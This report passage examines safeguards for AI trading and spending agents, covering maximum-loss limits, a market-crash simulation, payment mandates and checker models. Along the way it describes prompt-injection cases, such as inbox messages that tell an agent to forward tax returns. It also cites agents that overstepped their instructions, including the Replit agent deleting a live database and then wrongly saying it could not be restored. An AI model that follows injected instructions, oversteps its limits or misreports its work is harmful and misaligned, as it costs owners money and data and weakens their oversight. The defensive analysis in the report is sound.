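**maximum loss of the spread = ($100 − $95 − $1) × 100 = $400**

Without the second put, nobody has to take the shares off the trader's hands:

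**maximum loss without protection = ($100 − $1) × 100 = $9,900**

The bet on the stock is the same in both cases, so a check that compares the order with the agent's opinion of the stock would find nothing wrong.

The example keeps the $1 fixed for simplicity. In practice, the trader would collect more without the protective put because they wouldn't have to pay for it. If they sell one put for $2.50 and buy the protective put for $1.50, dropping the purchase raises the income from $100 to $250 and makes the maximum loss $9,750, so the more dangerous order would look more profitable on an approval screen.

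Selling a call can be worse. A call is uncovered, or naked, if the seller doesn't own the shares and has no other option that would supply them. The seller may then have to buy the shares however high the price, so the loss has no upper limit.

An order-size limit can't tell these trades apart, because each is for one contract. A spending limit doesn't help either, since the trader receives money. A limit on the maximum loss does:

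| Order for one contract | Maximum loss | Limit of 5 contracts | Maximum-loss limit of $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put spread | $400 | Allows it | Allows it |
| Put without protection | $9,900 | Allows it | Blocks it |
| Uncovered call | No upper limit | Allows it | Blocks it |

A broker can calculate an order's worst loss at expiry from its terms, without knowing why the agent placed it. This matters because text can mislead an agent without containing anything false, and a filter that looks for lies or hidden instructions would miss it. For example, protective puts expire worthless most of the time, and an agent that reads this may skip them to save money.

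The broker also has to check each half of a spread separately. If the sale goes through before the purchase, the owner is unprotected in the meantime. One of the contest projects avoids this by sending both halves as a single order.

A maximum-loss limit still allows plenty of bad trades. Option prices depend partly on implied volatility, which is how much traders expect the stock to move. Implied volatility tends to rise before a company reports its results and drop afterwards. Wang and Saxena give the example of a 30-day call bought when implied volatility is 80%. If implied volatility then drops to 25%, the call loses money unless the stock rises more than 8.7%. On a $100 stock, that call costs about $910 a contract under the standard pricing formula. If the stock rises only 5%, the contract is worth about $610, so the owner loses $300 despite being right about the direction. The limit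 would only ensure that the owner could afford to lose the whole $910.

### What the 26 systems enforce

| Finding | Systems |
|---|---|
| Enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model | 10 of the 22 that can place orders |
| Calculate the maximum loss and enforce a limit on it before the order | 4 of the 22 |
| Can trade with no required human step | 17 of all 26 |
| Can reach a loss with no upper limit | 13 of 26, including 6 of the 8 broker interfaces |
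| Authenticate the text they read | 0 of 26 |

The first figure is generous, because Wang and Saxena count mandatory human approval as a pre-trade limit. Three of the ten systems, including the interfaces of Interactive Brokers and TradeStation, seem to have qualified that way, which would leave only about seven with an automatic limit. The difference matters because people approve things they shouldn't, as Citigroup's trader did in 2022. A customer who sees a routine order that brings in $250 has little reason to refuse it. Approval would work better if the screen also showed the broker's calculation of the maximum loss, $9,750.

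Of the 17 systems that need no human step, ten have no approval check, and the other seven have one that the agent can pass or the owner can turn off. An unofficial connector for Charles Schwab accounts normally requires approval, but a documented setting called "jesus-take-the-wheel" removes that requirement.

The interfaces of OKX, Public and Webull have all the main gaps, since they let an agent sell uncovered options with no approval and no limit outside the model. Webull's code contains limits on the size and value of orders, but its options code never uses them. In 2012, Knight Capital likewise had a position limit that was not connected to its orders.

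The count of 13 systems assumes that the customer's account has the broadest options approval. US brokers must approve customers for particular kinds of options trading, and a customer without approval for uncovered options can't sell them through an agent either. Many users have narrower approval and are therefore less exposed. But brokers base approval on the customer's experience and finances, not on the software. Giving agents their own, lower approval level would prevent unlimited losses through all six broker interfaces without changing any agent's code.

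The other two brokers, Robinhood and Alpaca, already refuse uncovered options. They are also two of the four systems that calculate a maximum loss. The other two systems are small projects with zero and three stars, and each enforces eight safeguards outside the model, while no broker interface enforces more than three.

The scores have some weaknesses. One person did the first round of scoring, a language model helped with the rest, and no second person checked the judgments for consistency. The documents may also be wrong or out of date. For example, Robinhood's pages contain conflicting information about which options orders an agent can place. Wang and Saxena didn't test any running agent, and they found no public report of a loss caused by an agent trading options.

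### Fifteen designs on paper and seven in code

A September study looked at 15 academic designs for trading agents, mostly for stocks. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond, which can take minutes. TradingAgents, the most popular of the designs with more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, needed over four minutes per decision in its fastest configuration. None of the papers describes an agent that both records where its news came from and requires a second source before acting.

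Wang and Saxena found no stop-loss or position limit outside the model in the code of the seven designs that have published it. The omission is less serious because all seven are research programs that produce recommendations or run on past prices, and none can send an order to a broker. The danger is that somebody will connect one to a real account and assume that the safeguards described in the paper are in the code. For example, QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither.

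### Three models read one headline

To find out what these gaps could cost, Wang and Saxena first tested how three inexpensive models would trade. Each model held 300 shares and was given recent prices, its profit or loss and, in half the cases, an unsourced headline about an investigation of the company. It could buy, sell or hold.

With the headline, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. Without the headline, Luna never traded, DeepSeek usually sold after a sharp fall if its position was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought after a fall and sometimes sold.

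They also replayed hoaxes that had moved real markets, including a false report that hackers posted on the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. Luna almost always held its shares, and usually said that the report needed confirmation. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. But when the researchers replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases, so it had apparently recognised the old hoax but was no better at doubting a new one.

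### A crash that the exchange pause missed

The researchers then put up to 800 agents into a simulated market for one stock worth $100. Each agent managed 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times, following the choices its model had made in the tests. Other simulated investors bought when the stock was cheap, at a rate of 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100. Steady selling therefore pushes the price down until those purchases absorb it:

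**fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80**

Suppose investors sell 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The formula gives a fall of $2.50, close to the simulation's 2.6%. If 400 agents sell the same number within four minutes of a headline, or 500 a second, the formula gives a fall of $6.25. The simulated price fell further, by 9.6%, because each agent sold all its shares in one order and because the simulation makes prices more sensitive to selling when they are already volatile.

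The headline caused a crash, defined as a fall of at least 5%, in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300 or more.

Wang and Saxena added a version of Limit Up-Limit Down, with bands 5% above and below the five-minute average price. They ran the headline test 50 times with each model, using 200 agents and then 400. The trading pause didn't start in any of the 300 runs, because the agents' selling took about four minutes and the average fell along with the price.

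Suppose the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes. The last five minutes consist of one minute at $100 and four minutes that average $96:

**five-minute average = ($100 + 4 × $96) ÷ 5 = $96.80**

The lower band is 5% below that, at $91.96. The price has dropped 8% without touching it.

### How agents deepened a crash they didn't start

In another test, investors other than the agents started the crash by selling 220,000 shares in five minutes. That selling alone pushed the price down 9.2%, roughly the size of the 2010 Flash Crash. With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the price fell 17.3%.

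The first wave of selling left the agents with losses, and DeepSeek tends to sell when the price has fallen sharply and it is losing money. Each agent that sold pushed the price lower, so the next agent to decide saw a bigger fall and a bigger loss. The agents sold 66% of their shares at least 5% below what the stock was worth. When they made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the fall reached 35.9%, so a faster model would have deepened the fall.

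The 17.3% was the worst result of the three models. Gemini's agents deepened the crash only to 10.8%, and Luna's had no effect because they didn't react to prices. Someone choosing a model for a trading agent would have had no obvious way to predict these differences.

### Freezing orders and limiting losses

The researchers tested three safeguards outside the model. An order freeze stops the agents from placing new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall. A hard loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position and caps its holding at 300 shares. The third safeguard lets an agent act on news only if a second source confirms it. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

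| Safeguard | Fake headline | 120,000 shares sold by others | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no safeguard | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |

The order freeze worked against all three shocks. The loss limit was weaker against the headline because agents sold before they had lost anything. Requiring a second source prevented the headline crash but did nothing when agents were reacting to prices. In practice, this check would also sometimes fail because news outlets copy one another. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline still caused a crash in 88% of runs.

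The hard loss limit stops an agent from trading but doesn't sell its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with a stop-loss that sold the shares at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each sale set off more stop-losses, as happened on the GDAX exchange in 2017, so a stop-loss that protects one owner can cause a crash when hundreds of owners use it.

The order freeze sometimes stops agents for no good reason. In a calm hour, it froze the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents 2.4 times. The simulated market is also unusually quiet. Judging by the study's settings, a fall of about 15 cents in the $100 stock would trigger the freeze. A real version would adjust to each stock's normal movements, but it would probably still have more false alarms because real prices jump more often than simulated ones.

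The simulation also favours safeguards that keep people from selling. The stock's value normally stays at $100, so anyone who holds on gets their money back. In tests where bad news cut the stock's value by 8%, investors whose agents traded freely still did worse than those who held, because the agents sold too cheaply. But each test lasted an hour, so the results don't cover a decline that lasts for weeks.

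### How many agents a real crash would need

The agents in the main tests were copies of one another, which makes a crash more likely. Wang and Saxena also tested more varied groups. Mixing the three models hardly reduced crashes after the headline, since all three sold on it. Giving the agents five different investing styles reduced crashes with 200 agents to 4% of runs, but 400 agents still crashed the market every time. Letting each agent decide at its own interval, between one and ten minutes, helped most. It cut crashes with 400 agents to 13% of runs, although 600 agents still caused a crash in 97% of runs.

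More heavily traded stocks need more agents. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. The researchers point out that this is about 1% of the agentic accounts Robinhood had reported by September. But each simulated agent held $30,000 of stock, while the average agentic account at Robinhood contains about $1,250. The 1,500 agents therefore hold $45 million:

**$45 million ÷ $1,250 = 36,000 accounts**

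That is 18% of Robinhood's agentic accounts, and their owners would have to put all their money into the same stock. A crash like this is more plausible in a small company's shares, or if agents come to manage much larger sums.

### What other researchers have found

Nobody outside this pair of authors appears to have repeated the tests of the order freeze and loss limits, but other groups have studied whether AI agents trade alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models the same 64 market situations. They measured the part of each model's trading that the gap between the stock's price and its value didn't explain. If those leftover choices were independent, they would cancel out in a large group. If they are correlated, some of the variation remains however many agents there are:

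**variance of the group's average = (1 − r) × v ÷ N + r × v**

Here v is the variance for one agent, r is the average correlation between agents, and N is the number of agents. Only the first term shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues estimated v at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. Even a very large group would therefore have about half the variance of a single agent, whereas 100 independent agents would have 1%.

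More capable models behaved more alike, and it made no significant difference whether two models came from the same company. That supports Wang and Saxena's finding that mixing models offers little protection against a headline. But the 21 pairs compared came from only seven models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent observations would be.

In their simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that AI agents can also make prices more accurate. As agents replaced more of the traders who bought and sold at random, the price stayed closer to the stock's true value. These agents received an estimate of that value, while Wang and Saxena's had only prices and a headline. When every agent also read eight comments claiming that the estimate was far too high, pricing errors grew to five to seven times those in a market of random traders. The test was harsh because the comments all agreed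 and told the agents to use a lower value.

AI agents also behave more alike than people do in laboratory markets. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that agents kept prices close to fundamental value in an experiment where human traders tend to produce bubbles and crashes, and that the agents' final results were more similar than people's. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) also found less variety among agents than among people. Similar behaviour among agents is therefore fairly well established, but it is dangerous mainly when they are wrong at the same time.

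How easily fake news sways trading agents is less certain. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which it changed a trading agent's decision in only 26.7% of cases. Wang and Saxena's models, which sold in 77% to 100% of cases, had no other news to weigh against the headline. At a rate of 26.7%, about 107 of 400 agents would have sold, and the simulated market rarely crashed with so few sellers.

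Ren and colleagues also found conflicting evidence on herding, or copying what others do. In experiments at the US Federal Reserve, AI agents herded less than people, but in another study they copied analysts' ratings. Xia, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed 185 studies in *Agentic Trading*. They considered it plausible that agents could all sell together and cause a flash crash, but found no research on the effect of many agents on a market at scale.

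## Which trading safeguards work for general-purpose agents

Most safeguards for trading bots work because an order has a size in dollars and has to pass through a broker that can refuse it. An AI agent that shops, sends email and edits files also takes many actions that have no price and go through no broker. Spending limits carry over well to its purchases. For email and files, the owner has to set other limits, such as whom the agent can write to and what it can permanently delete.

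### How three agents spend money

OpenAI launched Dots, its personal agents, in September 2026. Each Dot has its own computer and works across the apps its owner connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Since November, Dots have also been able to pay for things through ChatGPT Wallet. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the steps. The owner adds a card once. Before each purchase, they see the items, the total and the chosen card, and approve with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network then issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and the charge goes to the real card.

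Meta's agent, Muse, asks the owner before it sends an email or makes a purchase, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). It pays through Link, Stripe's payment wallet, which more than a million businesses accept directly. At other businesses, Muse uses a virtual card from Stripe that works once, only for the approved purchase. The owner approves the total in the chat, and Muse never sees the card details.

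With Robinhood's credit card for agents, the owner can either approve each purchase in an app or set a monthly limit and let the agent buy without asking (Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*). The owner can also ask for an alert whenever a purchase exceeds a chosen amount, Fortune (2026) reports. The agent gets the number of its own virtual card and can read that card's settings and transactions, but nothing else in the customer's Robinhood accounts. This access is stricter than what Robinhood gives trading agents, which can read all of the customer's accounts there.

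Of the three, only Robinhood's card is designed for buying while nobody is watching, but OpenAI expects to move in that direction. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the company wants users to be able to delegate more over time. Approval of every purchase may therefore be temporary, so it makes sense to ask how well the other safeguards would work without it.

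### Four things a safeguard may need

Safeguards on trading bots depend on up to four conditions. Some need a quantity that software can measure, such as the value of an order, and some need a single point that every action passes through, such as the broker. An alert or a kill switch works only if somebody has time to react, and a refund requires a way to reverse what happened. A hard block on order size needs only the measurable quantity and the single point, which is one reason it works so well.

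Purchases have a price, so they meet the first condition, but they may not meet the second. PPC Land reports that an independent inspection of Muse's code found three separate checkout paths. A limit on one would not stop purchases made through another. Ortiz (2026) explains in *Dots opens up* that Dots can sign in to websites with passwords from a password manager. If a shop has the owner's card on file, a Dot that is signed in there might be able to buy something without using ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI runs a separate check before Dots act, which may catch this, but the face scan is part of the wallet. An owner can prevent such purchases by deleting saved cards from any shop where the agent has a login.

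Email passes through a single point too, the mail provider. But an agent with a browser can also send information out through a web form, a shared document or a calendar invitation.

| Safeguard | Payments | Email and files |
|---|---|---|
| Separate funds | Fully | Partly |
| Narrow, revocable credentials | Fully | Partly |
| Allowed recipients | Partly | Fully, for email |
| Size and rate limits | Fully | Partly |
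| Automatic stops | Partly | Partly |
| Human approval | Partly | Partly |
| Staged release of changes | Partly | Fully, for files |
| Logs | Fully | Fully |
| Refunds and other reversals | Partly | Not at all for leaked information |

### Separate funds and narrow credentials

A virtual card with its own limit caps what a shopping agent can spend, much as a sub-account caps what a trading bot can lose. If the agent keeps buying the wrong things, or a dishonest shop copies the card number, the issuer declines any charge that would exceed the limit. The owner can also delete the card without replacing their real one.

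For files, the closest equivalent to putting only $50 in a trading bot's account is giving the agent a folder of copies. An agent that sorts holiday photos can ruin the copies without touching the originals. For email, the owner can give the agent its own address, which works for newsletters and delivery notices. But an agent that helps with the owner's own correspondence needs access to their mailbox, and the owner has no similar way to limit the damage it could do there.

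Narrow credentials work even better for payments than they did for trading. Stripe's single-use card stops working after one purchase, whereas a trading bot's API key stays valid until someone revokes it. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's earlier checkout system, from 2025, limited payment tokens to specific merchants and amounts.

Muse's owner can likewise choose whether the agent only reads their mail or also sends it. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds that owners can set finer permissions within a service. But read access to a mailbox is much more powerful than read access to an exchange account. Many websites send password-reset links and login codes by email, so an agent that can read mail and open web pages may be able to get into accounts its owner never connected. Revoking the permission stops the agent from reading more mail, but it doesn't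 erase the information the agent has already read or passed on.

Meta keeps passwords and card details in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. This prevents the agent from revealing a password to a stranger who asks. Someone who misleads the agent could still get it to use the password, much as thieves could trade through 3Commas without seeing a customer's key.

### Recipients, sizes and rates

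A list of allowed recipients would have stopped aixbt's $100,000 payment to an attacker. It would also suit an agent that pays the rent and the electricity bill and orders from the usual grocer, but not one looking for the cheapest flight, which may come from a seller the owner has never heard of.

A list of approved recipients is easier to use for email, because most people's agents rarely need to write to strangers and a mail system can compare addresses exactly. Suppose an agent may write only to its owner's family and accountant. If a message in the inbox contains an instruction to forward last year's tax return to an unknown address, the mail system blocks the email even if the agent tries to send it. The list has to be kept outside the model, and the agent must not be able to add to it, because otherwise the malicious message could also instruct the agent to add the unknown address.

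Size limits transfer to purchases almost unchanged. Suppose an owner wants 12 cans of soup at $1.50 each, and the agent orders 12 cases of 12:

**intended cost = 12 × $1.50 = $18**

**actual cost = 12 × 12 × $1.50 = $216**

A limit of $100 per purchase would block the order. The mistake is the same kind as the Citigroup trader's, on a household scale, and an approval screen showing only "12 × soup" might not reveal it.

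A limit's reset date also matters. If a $500 monthly limit resets on the first of the month, someone who tricks the agent on the 31st and again the next day can make it spend $1,000 in two days. An additional daily or per-purchase limit would slow this down.

Ordinary purchases don't need the maximum-loss calculation that options orders do, because a buyer can't lose more than the price. Subscriptions are an exception. A trial that costs $1 for the first month and $40 a month after that will cost $441 over a year, but a $100 limit on each purchase would allow every payment. A single-use card would block the renewals, although the owner might still owe the money under the contract.

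An owner can limit how many emails an agent sends. If an agent that normally sends ten a day had a daily limit of 20 and tried to write to all 800 people in the address book, only 20 would get the message. But even one message can do serious harm if it contains the wrong attachment.

### Automatic stops and a deleted inbox

An automatic loss limit for a trading bot only has to track the account balance. For a shopping agent, the balance is much less informative, because buying the wrong printer for $300 reduces it by the same amount as buying the right one. Software can therefore react to how fast the agent spends, but not to the loss from a bad purchase.

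Card companies and shops already use a kind of automatic stop, the fraud filter. According to Pogorelec, OpenAI warns that these filters may flag an agent's legitimate purchases. Filters built to keep out automated buyers will raise many false alarms once automated buyers are normal customers. Online shopping also has no equivalent of a market-wide halt, because thousands of unrelated shops share no system that could pause sales to a faulty agent. The company that runs the agent would have to stop its purchases.

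For agents that handle files or email, a stop can halt the agent when its deletions reach a set limit. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete or archive, and told it not to act until she approved. It had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and when the agent shortened its conversation history to make room, it lost her instruction to wait. It began deleting emails in bulk. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer it was running on and stopped it.

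The agent had lost an important fact from its conversation, as Lobstar Wilde did the same month. Yue noticed almost at once, but she had no working kill switch on her phone. She could only send messages asking the agent to stop, and an agent can read such a message and keep going. A rule in the mail system that blocked more than, say, 20 deletions a minute would have paused the agent without anyone having to intervene.

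### How much human approval is worth

In February 2025 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and fees, without asking him. OpenAI had said that the agent would ask for confirmation before purchases, but it could evidently complete one without doing so. ChatGPT Wallet has a stronger design, because the card network doesn't issue a usable number until the owner has passed the security check.

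It is unclear whether people read what they approve. When Anthropic introduced an automatic checker for its programming agent, Claude Code, in March 2026, it reported that users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. Users may have approved requests without reading them, but if nearly all the requests were reasonable, approving nearly all of them was right.

The useful number would be the share of *harmful* requests that people approve. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are harmful, and the owner refuses 70:

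- If the owner reads carefully, the 70 refusals include all ten harmful requests.
- If the owner refuses at random, they catch 7% of the harmful requests, which is less than one.

Both owners have an approval rate of 93%. The figure also comes from programmers approving commands. Shoppers approving payments might be more careful because the money is their own, or they might be less used to checking. The figure does show how rarely people break the routine of pressing "yes". Citigroup's trader fell into the same routine and dismissed 711 warnings without reading most of them.

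Approval works better for payments than for email because there is less to check. An owner can check an item, a total and a card in a few seconds. To check an email, they have to read the whole draft, look at the recipients and open the attachments, and by then they have done much of the work they delegated.

Asking for approval less often probably helps. Teaching slides from UT Austin recommend that a programming agent always ask before actions that are irreversible and affect the outside world, but work freely on things it can undo inside a closed environment. Under that rule, an agent could reorganise a folder of copies without asking, and the owner would have more attention left for checking an email before it goes out.

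### Trying changes out and keeping records

Knight Capital installed new code in stages, but nobody checked that the stages were complete. An owner can also introduce an agent's new model or instructions in stages, starting with a $20 spending limit and raising it after a few weeks. This catches common mistakes but won't catch one that happens once in a thousand purchases, and no one can test a purchase on a copy of the shop first.

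An agent that works on files can do the whole job on a copy, and the owner can compare the two versions before accepting the changes. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's agent when it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on the first can't erase the second. This approach can still miss failures. Yue's test inbox was too small to make the agent shorten its conversation, so her test left out the one step that failed.

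The Replit agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he tried and succeeded. Like aixbt's contradictory posts, an agent's account of what it has done or what is now possible is weak evidence. Logs are useful only if ordinary software writes them as the actions happen.

With that condition, logs work as well for general-purpose agents as they do for trading bots. A card issuer records each charge whether or not the agent mentions it. A mail provider can record each message too, but the owner shouldn't rely on the "sent" folder if the agent has permission to delete from it. Meta promises a complete audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do. The record of plans is unusual and potentially more valuable, because an owner who sees a bad plan can still stop it.

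### The Binance theft of October 2026

Companies that build agents into their operations face the same problems with far more money at stake. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reports that Binance, after investigating, described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

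The tool was one of Binance's own. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that this was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. Hackers have used fake recruiters to get into crypto companies for years. If Segal is right, it would be a mistake to treat the whole $6.3 billion as a loss caused by an AI agent.

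Still, an intruder who hijacks a tool gets whatever access the company has given it, and the tool's actions look like normal business. Changing employees' passwords doesn't help while the tool's own credentials still work. After this theft, FINRA's suggestion that brokerage firms keep agents out of trading and payment systems seems less excessive than it might have before. If an agent does need that access, the firm can restrict transfers to a fixed list of destinations and delay large ones. Neither safeguard depends on anyone recognising that the agent has been hijacked.

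### Payment mandates

A shop that receives an order from an agent can't easily tell whether the owner wanted it. A payment mandate is a digitally signed record of what the owner authorised, which the shop or the payment company can check. The best-known design is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 with a group of payment companies.

In the original design, an owner who is present signs a *cart mandate* after seeing the exact items and price. An owner who will be away signs an *intent mandate* in advance, which sets conditions such as one pair of running shoes in size 9 for up to $120 before Friday. The agent later presents the mandate with the order. Changing even one character would make the signature invalid, so neither the agent nor the shop can change the $120 limit to $1,200.

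The check should happen at the point of payment. An August article in Fortune (2026) describes how a retailer would validate the signed record at checkout and compare the proposed purchase with it. A rule against buying would then stop the transaction even if the agent had wider access to the account. If the agent passed the job to another agent, the original limit would still apply. This is close to a hard block outside the model, but the owner can write a new one for each task.

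An agent that deals with several shops can use the same mandate twice. If it presents a mandate for one pair of shoes to two shops at the same moment, each shop sees a valid signature and a price under $120, and the owner gets two pairs. The signature proves what the owner allowed, but not whether the mandate has already been used, so one party that sees both payments, such as the card issuer, has to mark it as used.

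A mandate also can't fix a bad instruction. If the owner signs for "running shoes" and the agent buys a pair in the right size for $119 that the owner finds ugly, every check passes. The record would at least show who said what, which CoinMamba could not prove in the dispute with Binance and 3Commas.

### Card and bank rules

US law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50. A charge is unauthorised if someone made it without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. An owner who connects an agent to a card gives it authority to buy things, so the limit probably doesn't apply if the agent buys the wrong printer. Under Robinhood's terms, the customer likewise authorises the agent's transactions and is solely responsible for them.

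The case is harder if a hidden instruction on a web page made the agent buy a gift card for a thief. The owner authorised the agent but not the thief, and got no benefit. But the bank could argue that the agent paid with the owner's permission. The outcome is hard to predict because the rules predate such agents.

A separate federal rule, Regulation E, covers bank transfers and debit cards. A customer who loses a card generally owes at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of finding out, and up to $500 if they take longer. If they don't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows it, they may have to bear all later losses. Robinhood's *How long do I have to file a spending account dispute?* gives customers the same 60 days.

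Regulation E also generally treats a transfer as authorised if it is made by someone the customer gave their card or login to, until the customer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. If the same reasoning applies to agents, an owner who disconnects one after an accident should tell the bank as well as the agent's maker.

Ordinary consumer protections will solve many of the small problems. A cardholder can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, whoever ordered them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that purchases keep the card's existing protections for eligible disputes. Link's cover for Muse includes free returns on eligible purchases, which would cover the wrong printer whether or not anyone was at fault. Refunds take time, however. Robinhood tells customers to allow up to 15 business days for refunds on one of its cards, since the shop controls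 the timing.

Agents can also do some of this work. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a recently bought TV on sale for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves.

None of these routes helps when an agent loses money on a bad transaction that was processed correctly. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a proposal to fill that gap, the Agentic Risk Standard. Its designers include researchers at Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two startups. For a task such as writing a report, a neutral account would hold the agent's fee until someone verified the work. Before an agent could handle a customer's money, its provider would have to put up collateral. An underwriter could also charge a premium and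 promise to repay the customer if the agent failed.

The difficulty is setting the premium. Before costs and profit, a fair price is:

**premium = chance of failure × amount lost**

Suppose an agent converts $10,000 into Canadian dollars, and a failure loses all of it. If one conversion in 1,000 fails, the insurance premium is $10. If one in 100 fails, it is $100, and most people would rather do the conversion themselves. Nobody has a long record of such failures to base premiums on, and a new model can suddenly change the failure rate. The researchers accept that pricing is the main obstacle.

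They also describe the protection as certain, unlike safety training, which only makes failures less likely. But the protection is certain only while the underwriter can pay. If thousands of customers use the same model and it makes the same mistake for all of them on one day, the underwriter faces all their claims at once. In October 2025, some crypto exchanges had to take profits from winning traders even though they had insurance funds.

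### When the harm has no price

The harm from a leaked medical letter has no market price, so a dollar limit can't cap it and a refund can't make up for it. This is a serious objection to applying lessons from trading to general-purpose agents, because almost every harm in trading is a sum of money. Similarly, according to the UT Austin slides, recovery tools for programming agents can restore files but not privacy.

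Practical safeguards limit things that software can count or recognise, such as the number of messages, the recipients, the files an agent can open, and actions that nobody can undo. Meta uses this approach in its Agents Rule of Two. Under the rule, an unsupervised agent may have at most two of three abilities: reading text from untrusted sources, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. Removing any one of these prevents an attack in which the agent reads a malicious message, finds the medical letter and sends it to someone outside.

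An email assistant needs the first two, so Meta's example restricts the third. The agent may send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, and neither rule requires anyone to decide what a message is worth.

A delay can often make an irreversible action reversible. A mail system can hold an agent's messages for ten minutes before sending them, and move deleted files to a bin for 30 days instead of erasing them. This slows things down a little and uses some storage space. As with large withdrawals from an exchange, the delay helps only if a person or program checks the message before it goes out.

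These limits still miss some harm. An agent that sends one rude email to its owner's boss stays within any limit on the number of emails, their recipients and their attachments, and the owner can't undo the email's effect. The owner probably has to read drafts of messages like that before the agent sends them.

### Whether a capable agent can catch the mistake itself

One argument against strict limits is that a capable agent can notice when something is odd, which fixed-rule bots can't. A capable agent with access to Knight's email would very likely have read the warnings that the staff ignored, and an agent can see that 144 cans of soup is a strange order for one person. On this view, strict limits were made for less capable software and will mostly get in the way as agents improve.

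GPT-5.6 Luna rarely fell for the old market hoaxes in Wang and Saxena's tests, which is some evidence for this. Products already build on the idea. When Muse tries to reach the internet, a system called Sentinel allows the action, blocks it or refers it to the owner. Muse can't skip this check because Meta keeps Sentinel separate from it. Meta calls Sentinel an agent, though, and if it relies on a language model, a text that misleads Muse might mislead Sentinel too.

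Agents have a weaker record of checking themselves. Gemini apparently doubted one of those hoaxes only because it recognised the hoax. Lobstar Wilde checked its balance and drew the wrong conclusion, and the Replit agent was wrong about whether its owner could recover the data. Adding a second model as a checker helps, but it isn't reliable enough to be the only safeguard. Anthropic's checker for Claude Code approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. In the company's own tests, it missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user allowed. Newer models may well do better, but a good score on known cases is weak evidence that a model can stop an attacker who keeps trying new wordings.

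A checker and a fixed limit also do different jobs, so an owner doesn't have to choose between them. Suppose an agent attempts 12 bad purchases in a year, and a checker misses one in six:

**bad purchases that go through = 12 × 1/6 = 2**

If two of the 12 purchases get past the checker, a limit of $200 per purchase caps the owner's loss at $400. Without the limit, those two purchases could use up the whole credit line. If somebody finds a wording that gets past the checker every time, all 12 purchases go through, but the limit still caps the loss at $2,400.
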